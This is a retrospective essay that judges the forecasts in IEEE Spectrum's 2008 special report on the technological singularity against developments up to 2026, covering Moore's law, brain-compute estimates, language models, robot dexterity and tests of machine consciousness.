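# IEEE Spectrum's 2008 Special Report on the Singularity, Judged from 2026

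## What did IEEE Spectrum publish about the singularity in June 2008?

In June 2008 the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers devoted an issue to the technological singularity, the idea that greater-than-human intelligence will suddenly transform the world. IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008) contains essays by two neuroscientists, a roboticist, an economist, a philosopher and several others, along with short predictions from ten technology leaders. It ends with a piece by Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who launched the modern version of the idea.

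The forecasts are worth checking now because the believers' deadlines are close. Vinge had said he would be surprised if the singularity came after 2030. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose books made the idea famous, had promised machines of human-level intelligence by 2029. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist Quiggin (2026) republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book this October, because the book already contained nearly all the claims he was now reading about AI. He compares superhuman AI to fusion power, in that both are still 20 years away.

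That jibe doesn't fit Vinge or Kurzweil, whether or not it is fair to the field as a whole. In 2008 Vinge repeated the date he had given in 1993. Kurzweil gave 2029 in his 2005 book, repeated it in 2017 to Galeon and Reedy (2017), in *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, and still stood by it in September 2026, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*. Because neither man has moved his date, both could soon be proved wrong.

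### Where the dates come from

Vinge's date goes back to a talk at a NASA symposium in March 1993. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used the word to mean that technology creates minds greater than human and the old rules stop applying. He saw four ways this might happen: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks together with their users might do so, people might couple themselves to machines so closely that the pair counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. Most of these routes depend on hardware, which had been improving along a steady curve, so Vinge expected success within thirty years. Because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying such things for thirty years already, Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

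Vinge quotes the statistician I. J. Good to explain how one clever machine could lead to a transformed world. Good observed in the 1960s that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that beat people at every intellectual activity would therefore beat them at designing machines. Its successor would do better still, and this runaway loop would produce an "intelligence explosion." Vinge thought the human era might end within a month or two of the runaway's start, or even within a day or two (a runaway that fast is called a hard takeoff).

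In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes a broader singularity, a period in which technology changes so quickly that human life changes irreversibly, and in which people merge with their machines. He expected supercomputers to have enough power to emulate human intelligence by about 2010, and software models of that intelligence to follow by the mid-2020s. By the end of the 2020s, he expected computers to pass the Turing test by conversing well enough for judges to take them for people.

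The singularity proper he put at 2045, and AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the sum:

- In the early 2030s a thousand dollars will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second.
- The world will by then spend some 10¹² dollars a year on computing. That is 10⁹ lots of a thousand dollars, so each year's new machines will add at least 10²⁶ computations per second.
- Kurzweil puts all living human brains together at the same 10²⁶.
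- By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars alone will buy 10²⁶, and one year's new machines will have a billion times the capacity of the whole human race.

The arithmetic is fine, but the threshold is arbitrary. AI Impacts asks why matching all of humanity every year, in the early 2030s, should not already count as a profound disruption, and Kurzweil answers only that it isn't profound enough. His price forecast is also demanding. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes about thirty doublings in at most fifteen years, or one every six months. Kurzweil put the pace in 2005 at about one a year, so he needs the growth rate itself to keep rising. On software, he argues that scientists' understanding of the brain is improving exponentially, but AI Impacts notes that he never puts this in years or compares it with the hardware.

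Even Kurzweil's prediction for 2045 has changed. He told Galeon and Reedy that people would multiply their intelligence a billionfold by then, but itmania.hu gives his 2026 figure as up to a millionfold.

### The essays and the editorial

Glenn Zorpette, an editor at the magazine, opened the issue with IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture*. By his account the editors invited half a dozen people whose achievements and writings had impressed them, and with a few exceptions chose people who had neither embraced "singularity dogma" in public nor rejected it. The result leaned towards doubt all the same. Zorpette introduced three of the contributors, the nanotechnology researcher Richard Jones, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann and the semiconductor researcher Bill Arnold, as explaining where singularitarian visions are "myopic". The subtitle of Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, calls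 the story of the singularity "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong". Apart from Arnold's contribution and the ten short answers, the main pieces were these:

| Author | Piece | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Wallich | Who's Who in the Singularity | A scorecard of believers, doubters and agnostics |
| John Horgan, science writer | The Consciousness Conundrum | How little anyone knows about how brains make minds |
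| Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, neuroscientists | Can Machines Be Conscious? | A theory of consciousness, with a test |
| Rodney Brooks, roboticist | I, Rodney Brooks, Am a Robot | Intelligent machines that arrive gradually |
| Sally Adee, journalist | Reverse Engineering the Brain | An effort to map the brain and re-create it |
| Robin Hanson, economist | Economics of the Singularity | Growth once machines can do human work |
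| Richard Jones | Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture | The physics that stands in the way of medical nanorobots |
| Nordmann | Singular Simplicity | The weakness of arguing from trends |
| Tekla Perry, journalist | Ray Kurzweil and Neil Gershenfeld | Two views of how computers and reality will merge |
| Vernor Vinge | Signs of the Singularity | A reply to sceptics, and symptoms to watch for |

Kurzweil wrote none of the essays. He appears in Perry's double portrait, and otherwise mostly as a target.

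The promise that some people now alive will live indefinitely annoyed Zorpette most. His first reason for rejecting it, "Because we all know it's wrong," is not an argument, but he went on to give better ones. He argued that readers have to take the extrapolations on trust, that the forecasters have a poor grasp of neuroscience, and that their timetable is just short enough to save their own lives. The convenient timetable is a fair reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that the timetable is wrong. Kurzweil had also been a little more careful than Zorpette allowed. He wrote that people would live as long as they want, and called this subtly different from living forever.

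The dispute continues. In July 2026, *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026) reported Kurzweil's newest prediction, that by 2032 medicine will add at least a year of healthy life for every year that passes. Gefen found scientists intrigued but far from convinced. The prediction can at least be tested within a few years, unlike the claim that a person will live indefinitely, which nobody can ever confirm.

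Zorpette called the brain "a very powerful and very odd computer" and thought a machine would eventually re-create all its functions, including consciousness. But people who fear death want the conscious machine within 25 years at most, he wrote, and that timetable "grossly overestimates the speed of technical progress." Twenty-five years from June 2008 is June 2033, so there are more than six years left to test his forecast. He made no comparable claim about when a machine would merely match human abilities.

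Zorpette also expected computers to become "stupendously powerful" in the coming years. That prediction looks right in 2026, but he gave no quantity or date, so it is hard to see what would have proved it wrong.

Hanson read the whole issue when it came out and was saddened by it. He wrote on his blog that opponents rarely engaged one another closely enough to find out where they disagreed, and that only Vinge directly answered anyone else. Each side could go on believing that the other had missed its point. Hanson had tried to fix this before by inviting 34 people to take part in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, which he hoped would be more focused than the usual wide-ranging talk.

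Some of the printed text also needs to be read with care. Hanson disclosed that his essay opened more boldly in print than in the last draft he had sent. In the draft, he wrote that the economy of our grandchildren's time would follow a break that "may" be "just as dramatic" as the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but in the magazine he expects a more dramatic one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that Wallich's scorecard labeled him a true believer who expects the singularity within 30 years, while correctly quoting him as giving superintelligence less than a 50% chance by 2033. Only the quotation is useful for scoring his forecast.

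### Four claims under one name

Part of the reason the contributors talked past one another is that they were discussing different things. Zorpette thought a conscious machine was central to every version of the singularity. For Vinge the essence was superhuman intelligence, and Horgan wrote mainly about brain implants and uploading. At least four separate claims are in play:

1. Machines reach the full range of human mental abilities (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) and then pass it.
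2. Intelligent machines design more intelligent machines, ever faster, in a runaway.
3. Machines become conscious, meaning that they have experiences of their own and don't just behave intelligently.
4. People upload their minds into computers and so escape death.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject the rest. Jeff Hawkins, one of the ten technology leaders, expected machines more intelligent than people but denied that this would lead to runaway improvement. His position is coherent, because Good's argument shows only that a superhuman machine could design a better one, not how much better or how soon. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress may stall. Consciousness is a separate question, since a machine might do all of a person's work and experience nothing. Uploading also requires a way to scan one particular brain finely enough to run a working copy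 (whole brain emulation), which the other claims do not.

Zorpette's editorial mainly criticizes uploading and immortality. He admitted that some versions of the singularity do without "the life-everlasting stuff", and he had little to say against those. If nobody ever uploads a mind, he will have been right about Kurzweil's vision of immortality, but whether machine intelligence could undergo runaway growth will remain an open question.

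### How to score a forecast

This report judges each forecast as held if events bore it out, failed if events refuted it, open if its date has not yet come, or uncheckable if its wording is too vague for any event to settle it. The programmer Dan Luu made a similar judgment to the last of these in a review of well-known futurists, where he found John Naisbitt's predictions "too vague to score".

A forecast's date and the argument behind it should be judged separately, because one can fail without the other. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his point about machines designing machines didn't depend on that date. Kurzweil expected human-level AI to come from reverse-engineering the brain. If it arrives by 2029 through some other route, he will have been right about the date but wrong in much of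 his reasoning.

Vague wording is the bigger problem. The science journalist John Rennie gave an example in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2010. Kurzweil had told an audience in 2005 that "By 2010 computers will disappear", by which he meant that they would be embedded in clothing and surroundings. No reading of this prediction makes it both right and informative. It was wrong if taken literally, and if it meant that small smart devices would be everywhere, it had come true before he said it, because BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002.

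Kurzweil graded himself more kindly. Of the 108 predictions he made in 1999 for 2009, he counted 89 as entirely correct and another 13 as "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a few years, for a total of 102, or 94.4%. Rennie examined how Kurzweil defended some of these predictions. Kurzweil had forecast that three-dimensional chips would be common in 2009, and he insisted that many if not most chips were already three-dimensional. But a 2008 market survey expected such devices to have about a quarter of the memory market, and 6% of the rest, by 2015. Kurzweil had also predicted eyeglasses that project images into the eye, and he replied that he had never said they would be common.

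Kurzweil was answering a blogger who had picked out seven apparent misses, and he was right that seven selected failures are weak evidence about the accuracy of all 108 predictions. The remedy is to score every prediction by a rule fixed beforehand, but Kurzweil chose his rule afterwards.

The same rule must apply to sceptics. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, analysed two famous attacks on AI, by the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, in the same way as Kurzweil's forecasts. That seems right, because sceptics can be just as evasive. Gordon Moore told Spectrum roughly "not for a long time", which gives no date by which he could be proved wrong. The physicist Steve Hsu responded to the issue in a blog post, *The Singularity, AI and IEEE* (2008), and doubted that a machine would pass "a strong version of the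 Turing test" in his lifetime. That sets a rough deadline, but unless he specifies the number of judges, their expertise and the length of the conversation, he can always ask for a harder test.

Brooks has made both testable and hard-to-test forecasts. For *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), IEEE Spectrum asked when computers would be as capable as the brain. He changed the question to ask about machines "recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans", and answered that this was well over 100 years away. Because he added consciousness, a machine could match people at every task without proving him wrong, as long as anyone doubted that it felt anything. On 1 January 2018, however, he published the kind of dated predictions Rennie had wanted from Kurzweil, covering self-driving cars, AI and space travel up to 2050. Brooks (2019), *Predictions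 Scorecard, 2019 January 01*, is his first annual attempt to score them.

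## What did the ten technology leaders predict, and how have their answers held up?

For "Tech Luminaries Address Singularity", IEEE Spectrum asked ten people when the singularity would occur, when machines would become conscious, and how much longer Moore's law would last, and printed a comment from each. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) Only three gave a date within 70 years, or by 2078.

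| Respondent | Known for | When the singularity will occur | Main comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas Hofstadter | Computer models of thought | Probably not for a couple of centuries | Intelligence is far more complex than believers think |
| Jeff Hawkins | Founding Palm and Numenta | Never, if it means a runaway | Machines will exceed people, then meet limits |
| John Casti | Simulations of complex systems | Within 70 years | The idea is sound and only the timing is in doubt |
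| T. J. Rodgers | Founding Cypress Semiconductor | Does not believe in it | We would have seen one by now |
| Eric Hahn | Software start-ups, Netscape | Within 70 years | Better health and education for people would matter more |
| Gordon Bell | Designing minicomputers | No date within 70 years | Supports the notion, but cannot see the steps |
| Steven Pinker | Psychology of language | "Never, ever" | Imagining a future is no evidence for it |
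| Gordon Moore | Co-founding Intel, Moore's law | Not for a long time, if at all | Human bodies are a gap that intellect does not close |
| Jim Fruchterman | Technology for social causes | Within 70 years | Plausible, as a major shift in the rate of change |
| Esther Dyson | Investing in new technology | No date within 70 years | The one that interests her will come from biology |

The predictions of Casti, Hahn and Fruchterman can't be proven wrong before 2078, so they remain open. They were also much less risky than Vinge's prediction of 2030.

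The comments vary widely in quality. Rodgers compared the singularity to extraterrestrial life, which "we would have seen" already if it were there. But an invention that nobody has made yet leaves no traces, and the same argument would have ruled out aeroplanes in 1900. Bell made a better objection, that he had trouble seeing the specific break points at which exponential growth would carry computing from one stage to the next. This was a gap in the case for the singularity in 2008, because believers could plot the speed of chips but could not say which program would turn that speed into thought. Fruchterman remarked that futurists are much better at projecting simple measures such as Moore's law than changes in human society.

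### Hofstadter changes his mind

Hofstadter's Pulitzer-winning *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) is about how a mind could arise from mindless parts, so he had no objection in principle to a thinking machine. He told IEEE Spectrum that the singularity might happen someday, but he thought life and intelligence were far more complex than its believers seemed to realise. If it did, he said, the consequences would be enormous, because the highest sentient beings on the planet would no longer be human.

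Hofstadter also didn't want the singularity to happen. In an interview that Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* picked up in 2008, he said he preferred a world where computers are "still very very stupid". Zorpette had distrusted Kurzweil's timetable because it suited Kurzweil so well, but a delay of two centuries suited Hofstadter too. Neither man's motive shows whether his date is right.

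In 2006, Hofstadter made a sharper objection to Kurzweil's graphs, which was that an exponential curve has no "knee", or point where it turns sharply upwards. If a quantity doubles every year, a graph of the last ten years has the same shape as a graph of any other ten, once the vertical axis is rescaled. The steep part therefore always seems to be starting about now. Any special date has to come from something other than the curve, such as an estimate of what the brain can do.

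In June 2022 Hofstadter was still unimpressed by existing AI. In an essay for The Economist, he described how he and a colleague had asked OpenAI's language model GPT-3 nonsense questions, such as when the Golden Gate Bridge was carried across Egypt for the second time. GPT-3 gave a date. A year later, he told the game designer Amy Jo Kim in a podcast interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he thought machines would soon eclipse people. He had never expected deep thinking from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, and he took his surprise as a sign that he had been naive.

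Hofstadter had already been wrong about chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might prefer to talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could only play chess.

I think he made both mistakes because he assumed that engineers would have to understand a mental ability before they could reproduce it. He has said much the same himself.

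Developers build a language model by adjusting billions of numbers in a network until it predicts text well. They don't write down rules of grammar or reasoning, and abilities appear that nobody designed. By July 2025, models that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had trained partly in this way had reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Hofstadter's forecast runs until about 2208, but he has given it up, and the complexity of the mind no longer looks like a reason to expect centuries of delay.

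### Pinker's "never"

Pinker gave the firmest answer of the ten on the singularity, "Never, ever," and predicted that Moore's law would last ten more years. On machine consciousness, he thought machines already route information the way a conscious mind does, but that nobody will ever know whether they have first-person experience.

His first reason was that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely, or even possible. The domed cities, underwater cities, jet-pack commuting, mile-high buildings and nuclear-powered cars he had read about as a child had not arrived. His second reason was that processing power "is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems."

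Pinker is right that being able to imagine something doesn't make it likely, but this doesn't answer Vinge or Good. Good based his argument on machines designing machines, not on his ability to picture a superhuman one. Anyone who rejects that argument has to say where it fails, as Hawkins tried to do. Pinker's list also includes only predictions that failed. Moon landings and video calls were common in the same futuristic fantasies, and a believer could make an equally good list of predictions that came true.

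Pinker returned to the subject in June 2022, in a debate that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published on his blog. By then he objected mainly to the concept of artificial general intelligence. He found most definitions either circular, because they rely on an unexplained word such as "smarter", or mystical, because they describe a power to solve any problem. Aaronson thought the concept didn't need a general theory of intelligence, since one can imagine a mind like Einstein's running far faster.

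The complaint is partly fair as a response to loose talk of omniscient machines, but it also makes Pinker's answer of "never" harder to judge. If the singularity has no coherent definition, no event could count as one and prove him wrong. His answer could still turn out to be wrong under Vinge's definition, in which machines more intelligent than people transform the world.

### Moore and Hawkins on the limits of intellect

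Moore said he didn't know why he felt sceptical, but then argued that human evolution had produced much more than intellect. People can manipulate their fingers and the rest of their bodies, and he did not see how machines would ever match all that, even once they had surpassed people in intellect.

In that last clause, Moore concedes most of what Vinge's argument requires. Vinge's singularity needs a machine of greater than human intelligence, but that machine doesn't need hands. Moore's objection is a reason to expect a slower transformation, but it gives little reason to expect none. A machine could design a better chip in an afternoon, but people would still have to build the factory until robots match human dexterity. Moore died at his home in Hawaii on 24 March 2023, aged 94, according to Future Timeline's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023)* (2023). OpenAI had released GPT-4 ten days earlier.

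Hawkins expected machines to become more intelligent than humans, perhaps quickly. He thought they would be creative and communicate through language, and that some would be self-aware. His argument is the most useful of the ten because he accepted all this and still ruled out a runaway increase in intelligence, for two separate reasons.

Hawkins's first argument is that intelligence comes largely from experience and training, and only partly from brain size and algorithms. A newly designed machine would have to learn a field before it could advance it, and some of that learning means waiting for real-world results. More thinking would not shorten a five-year clinical trial, for example. In his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins still argued that an intelligence explosion cannot happen because new knowledge has to come from contact with the world. The argument is strong for medicine but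 weak for mathematics or software, where a machine can check its own work at computer speed.

The second reason is that exponential growth uses up exponential amounts of matter, energy and time. If a computer could design faster computers, Hawkins argued, progress would speed up for a while, but physics limits how fast any computer can run, so the world "would end up in the same place" a little sooner.

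He is right that there must be a limit, but the argument doesn't say where it is. Growth towards a ceiling usually follows an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

*dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K)*

Here *x* is the level reached, *r* the rate of growth and *K* the ceiling. While *x* is small compared with *K*, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. Hawkins's conclusion follows if the ceiling for machine intelligence is just above the human level, but if it is a thousand times higher, the world could change beyond recognition long before the curve starts to flatten. AI systems already do a growing share of AI research, which is consistent with his argument but doesn't follow from it.

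### What became of Moore's law

Sceptics and believers largely agreed on when Moore's law would end. Pinker's ten years ran out in 2018. In a Reuters story from the same period, preserved in Warp2Search's *Intel's Moore muses on end of technology maxim*, Moore himself thought the end might come in as little as ten years. Kurzweil, in Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, expected the law to end around 2019, when features on a chip would be only a few atoms wide, but he thought new computer architectures would keep up the exponential growth.

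Moore later said that he could never see more than a couple of chip generations ahead, after which there always seemed to be a wall.

Sources disagree about whether and when Moore's law ended. Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, declared it over after fifty years, which would put the end at around 2015. TechInsights, a firm that analyses chips, explains that people define the law differently. Some count only the density of transistors, some also require the cost of each transistor to fall, and some extend the law to computing power in general. The density of ordinary processors stopped doubling at the old pace long ago, while graphics processors, which run most AI, kept improving. TechInsights accuses Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes graphics processors, of choosing the definition that favours his own products.

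Nvidia's chips make a convenient check. The GT200, launched in the month of the special report, had 1.4 billion transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of March 2024 had 208 billion. That is 7.2 doublings in just under 16 years, or one every 2.2 years. But Blackwell joins two large pieces of silicon in one package. Counting only one gives 6.2 doublings, or one every 2.5 years.

Growth slowed but did not stop. Pinker's forecast roughly held if we require a doubling every two years on a single piece of silicon, but it was too pessimistic if we count whole processors. The magazine's question did not specify which measure to use. Kurzweil's expectation that growth would continue by other means has done fairly well, although these figures are nowhere near the doubling every six months that his calculation for 2045 requires.

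### Did computers match the brain by 2010?

In his closing essay, Vinge cited a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec estimated the brain's raw computing power at about 10¹³ operations per second and, based on how fast computers were improving, projected that hardware for roughly human performance would be available by 2010.

By that measure Moravec was early. In June 2008 IBM's Roadrunner, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, became the first to sustain 10¹⁵ operations per second, a hundred times the speed he had specified.

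Horgan did a different sum in the same issue. He took a quadrillion synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and assumed that each handles ten signals per second:

*10¹⁵ × 10 = 10¹⁶ operations per second*

He wrote that supercomputers would pass this figure within a decade if trends continued. Japan's K computer passed it in November 2011, a little over three years later.

Both hardware forecasts came true, but no machine could think like a person in 2010 or 2011. The estimates of the brain's computing power may have been too low. The neurobiologist Steven Rose told Horgan that the brain probably also computes above and below the level of the synapse, through genetic and hormonal processes, so its true power might be many orders of magnitude greater. An underestimate would matter less than it seems as long as computing power keeps growing exponentially. If the brain is a thousand times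 more powerful than Moravec thought, computers would need ten more doublings to match it, which would take ten years at one doubling a year or twenty at one every two years.

More likely, the software did not exist. By 1998 Moravec had moved his forecast for human-level AI to 2040. His hardware forecast was correct but of little use for predicting human-level AI, because a computer's speed only limits what a program can do, and someone still has to write the program.

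### Was processing power pixie dust after all?

Pinker's claim that processing power is not pixie dust looked weakest around 2020. That year, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a language model's error in predicting text fell smoothly as the computation used to train it rose. The error was proportional to *C*^−0.05, where *C* is the computation, so ten times as much computation cut the error by about 11%. The pattern held over many orders of magnitude, which meant developers could get a better model by buying more chips.

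But the algorithms were improving too. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency increased about sixfold a year. At that rate, reaching the same capability two years later takes one thirty-sixth of the computation, whereas Moore's law only doubles the number of transistors on a chip in that time.

Developers still use an enormous amount of computation. Public estimates put the largest training runs at about 10²⁶ operations or more. A brain performing 10¹⁶ operations a second, the rate in Horgan's calculation, would take more than 300 years to do that many. Progress in algorithms also depends on computing power, because researchers find better algorithms largely by experiment. A laboratory with more computing power can test more ideas, and test them at the scale where they matter.

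Pinker was literally right, because the same chips running the algorithms of 2008 would not have produced the models of 2026. But Vinge had made this point in the same issue when he said progress depended on whether "the software people" could exploit Moore's law. They did, in large part because processing power was cheap. Pinker's remark is a good warning against forecasts that rest on hardware alone, such as Moravec's, but it does little to justify saying "never".

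### The survey of 2017

Spectrum's 2017 survey, in which Brooks changed the question, went to another group of technologists and visionaries and also asked how machines as capable as the brain would change the world. Crowder (2017) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that their beliefs "come in all over the lot." One respondent thought machines would match the brain by 2029, while another said it might take many hundreds of years.

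Afflictor's *We Cannot Possibly Imagine What It Will Be Like* notes that nobody in the 2017 survey called conscious machines impossible. This does not show that opinion had softened since Pinker's "never", because the two surveys had different questions and largely different respondents. Hofstadter and Hawkins had not called intelligent machines impossible in 2008 either.

People who appeared in both issues make a better comparison, and they had hardly moved towards the believers. Kurzweil kept his date and Hanson kept his forecast of explosive economic growth. Brooks's answer had become far more pessimistic. In 2008 he strongly suspected that machines with cognition and consciousness recognisably like ours would not arrive before 2030, and by 2017 he put them well over a century off. Both answers can be true, since the first only sets an earliest date.

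In the same month, June 2017, researchers at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and the language models that followed it. Those models gave people who expected centuries of work a reason to reconsider, and by 2023 they had changed Hofstadter's mind.

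## Have machines passed the tests that the report's scientists set?

Two of the 2008 essays contain tests that anyone can now check. Rodney Brooks listed four abilities an AGI would need, each at the level of a young child. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi proposed a picture test for consciousness.

### Brooks's four abilities

In IEEE Spectrum, Brooks asked for a machine with the object recognition of a 2-year-old, the language of a 4-year-old, the manual dexterity of a 6-year-old and the social understanding of an 8-year-old. He chose children's abilities because he thought evolution might have built higher intelligence on top of them. He wrote that such a machine might take 10 years or 100, a range from 2018 to 2108 that barely counts as a forecast. When the shorter period ran out, his *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV* still listed children's abilities as goals for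 researchers.

**Object recognition.** A 2-year-old can recognize soccer cleats and suede oxfords as shoes without having seen either before. In 2008 the best vision programs made mistakes that no child makes. In Horgan (2008), *The Consciousness Conundrum*, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, conceded that computers couldn't even tell cats from dogs without painstaking programming. Less than six years later, the winner of a Kaggle contest sorted photographs of cats and dogs with 98.9% accuracy, using a network that had learned the difference from labelled examples.

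Later models didn't need labelled examples of each category. OpenAI's CLIP (2021) learned from 400 million captioned pictures, then sorted photographs into a thousand categories with 76% accuracy without further training. This doesn't quite match what the child does, because the 400 million pictures must have included many soccer cleats. Machine vision also has odd gaps. In January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7% on BabyVision, a set of 388 visual puzzles that need little language, while adults scored 94.1%. But those puzzles involve tasks such as following tangled lines and matching shapes, whereas Brooks's test was to recognise unfamiliar examples of ordinary things, which machines can now do.

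**Language.** A 4-year-old can hold a conversation despite idioms, strange accents, background noise and half-finished sentences, and can correct a foreigner's grammar. Most of this was hard or impossible for computers in 2008. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat by text for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a human character, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time.

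Typed conversations don't test how machines handle accents and noise, so speech recognition needs separate evidence. Canary-Qwen, an Nvidia model that led a public ranking in mid-2025, got under 2% of words wrong in clearly read audiobooks and about 10% wrong in recordings of meetings. Noise is still a problem, but a 4-year-old would also struggle to follow a meeting. Machines have passed this test too, and Brooks largely agrees. In September 2025, he wrote in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that learning from data had spectacularly transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, and that language models had surprised everyone.

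**Social understanding.** In Brooks's example, a girl sees her mother put a chocolate bar in a drawer. After the mother leaves, the girl's brother takes the chocolate. An 8-year-old knows that the mother still believes the chocolate is in the drawer. In a study published in 2024, Michal Kosinski gave language models 40 puzzles of this kind. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as 6-year-olds do.

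Models could solve such puzzles and still fail to apply the same information when predicting behaviour. In one story from SimpleToM, a set also from 2024, a shopper picks up a sealed can of crisps that have gone mouldy inside. GPT-4o nearly always answered correctly that the shopper was unaware of the mould, but it correctly predicted what such characters would do next only about half the time, often answering that they would complain when they would in fact pay. Models that reason at length before answering did much better.

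Machines pass the test in written form, but Brooks also wanted the perception behind the judgement. A robot in the kitchen would have to notice who was watching the drawer, and there is little evidence that any robot does this reliably. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (July 2026), Brooks still expected no robot before 2050 to have "any real idea" of human existence in the way a 6-year-old does. That forecast can't be checked unless he says what would count as a real idea.

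**Dexterity** is the test that machines have clearly failed. A 6-year-old can tie shoelaces, pick up a playing card from a table, and handle unknown objects inside a bag without looking. In 2008 a robot could do at most one of these things, with one particular object.

Robots have since become much better at single tasks. In 2024, Google DeepMind's ALOHA Unleashed system learned to tie a shoelace from thousands of human demonstrations. It succeeded in about 70% of trials when the shoe was neatly placed and about 40% when it wasn't. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, has proposed a robot Olympics of fifteen household tasks, such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that its robots could do several of them, including using a key and washing a greasy pan, and that about half of all attempts succeeded. But the company had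 to train the robots separately for each task, which wouldn't be necessary for a child.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in February that investors are still putting billions of dollars into humanoid robots. Brooks thinks much of this money is wasted, because companies such as Tesla and Figure want robots to learn from videos of people's hands, and video leaves out touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 pressure sensors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she drops and fumbles matches and takes four times as long, even though she can still see what she is doing.

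Brooks also argues that machine learning worked for speech, pictures and text because engineers had already found ways to record and transmit them so that people could understand them later. Those recordings provided the right data for learning. No one has developed comparable technology for touch.

This is a good explanation of the delay, but it doesn't show how much touch a robot needs. Physical Intelligence got its results with cameras and simple grippers. Brooks also has a commercial interest. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why they should fund it if humanoids will soon take over.

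Brooks expects dexterous robot hands to become generally available no earlier than 2030 and hopes they will be by 2040. That is more optimistic than his 2008 essay, which suggested mid-century. Gordon Moore was right that fingers would be harder for machines than intellect, but a machine can surpass people intellectually without dexterous hands.

### Theorems before shoelaces

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it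 as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, November 2026) describes an outside mathematician's computer checks, which also confirmed the proof.

AI has therefore solved a problem that mathematicians couldn't solve for 167 years, but robots have not yet mastered handling the contents of a child's pocket. Brooks had the order reversed, treating the child's skills as a foundation for higher intelligence. They may have been one for humans, but AI reached research mathematics without the manual skills. Hans Moravec had pointed out in 1988 that it is easier to give computers adult reasoning than the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Brooks's own argument about data helps explain why, since mathematicians write down their work but nobody writes down what it feels like to find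 a coin among keys.

He doubted that AGI would arrive before 2030, and that forecast has three more years to run. If AGI requires all four abilities, he will probably be right, because he doesn't expect robot hands to be dexterous enough until 2030 at the earliest. As a forecast about intellectual ability alone, it already looks too pessimistic.

### A picture test for consciousness

In *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, Koch and Tononi (2008) proposed testing whether a machine could look at any picture and explain what was happening. Their example is a frame from the film *Repo Man*. A person sees at once that it shows a robbery, probably in a liquor store. The machine would have to recognize this too, and say which objects are present or missing, where they are relative to one another, and what is causing what. For instance, one man has his hands up because the other is pointing a gun at him.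 The machine would count as being as conscious as a person only if, for every scene, a judge couldn't tell its answers from a human's.

They wrote that no program came close to passing. They correctly predicted that software would "very soon" label thousands of common objects, but they thought it would never infer a robbery from a man, a gun and a terrified customer unless a programmer had explicitly written that rule.

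In 2018, Rowan Zellers and colleagues assembled 290,000 questions about film scenes, many of which ask why a person is doing something. A program must choose both the correct answer and the correct reason for it. People got both right 85% of the time, and the researchers' best program did so 44% of the time. By 2023, a model called GPT4RoI had reached 81.6%. Today's leading chatbots will describe almost any photograph on request, including what seems to be missing from it. The claim that "no program comes close" has been false for years, though the BabyVision puzzles suggest that a determined judge could still find images that some of these chatbots get wrong.

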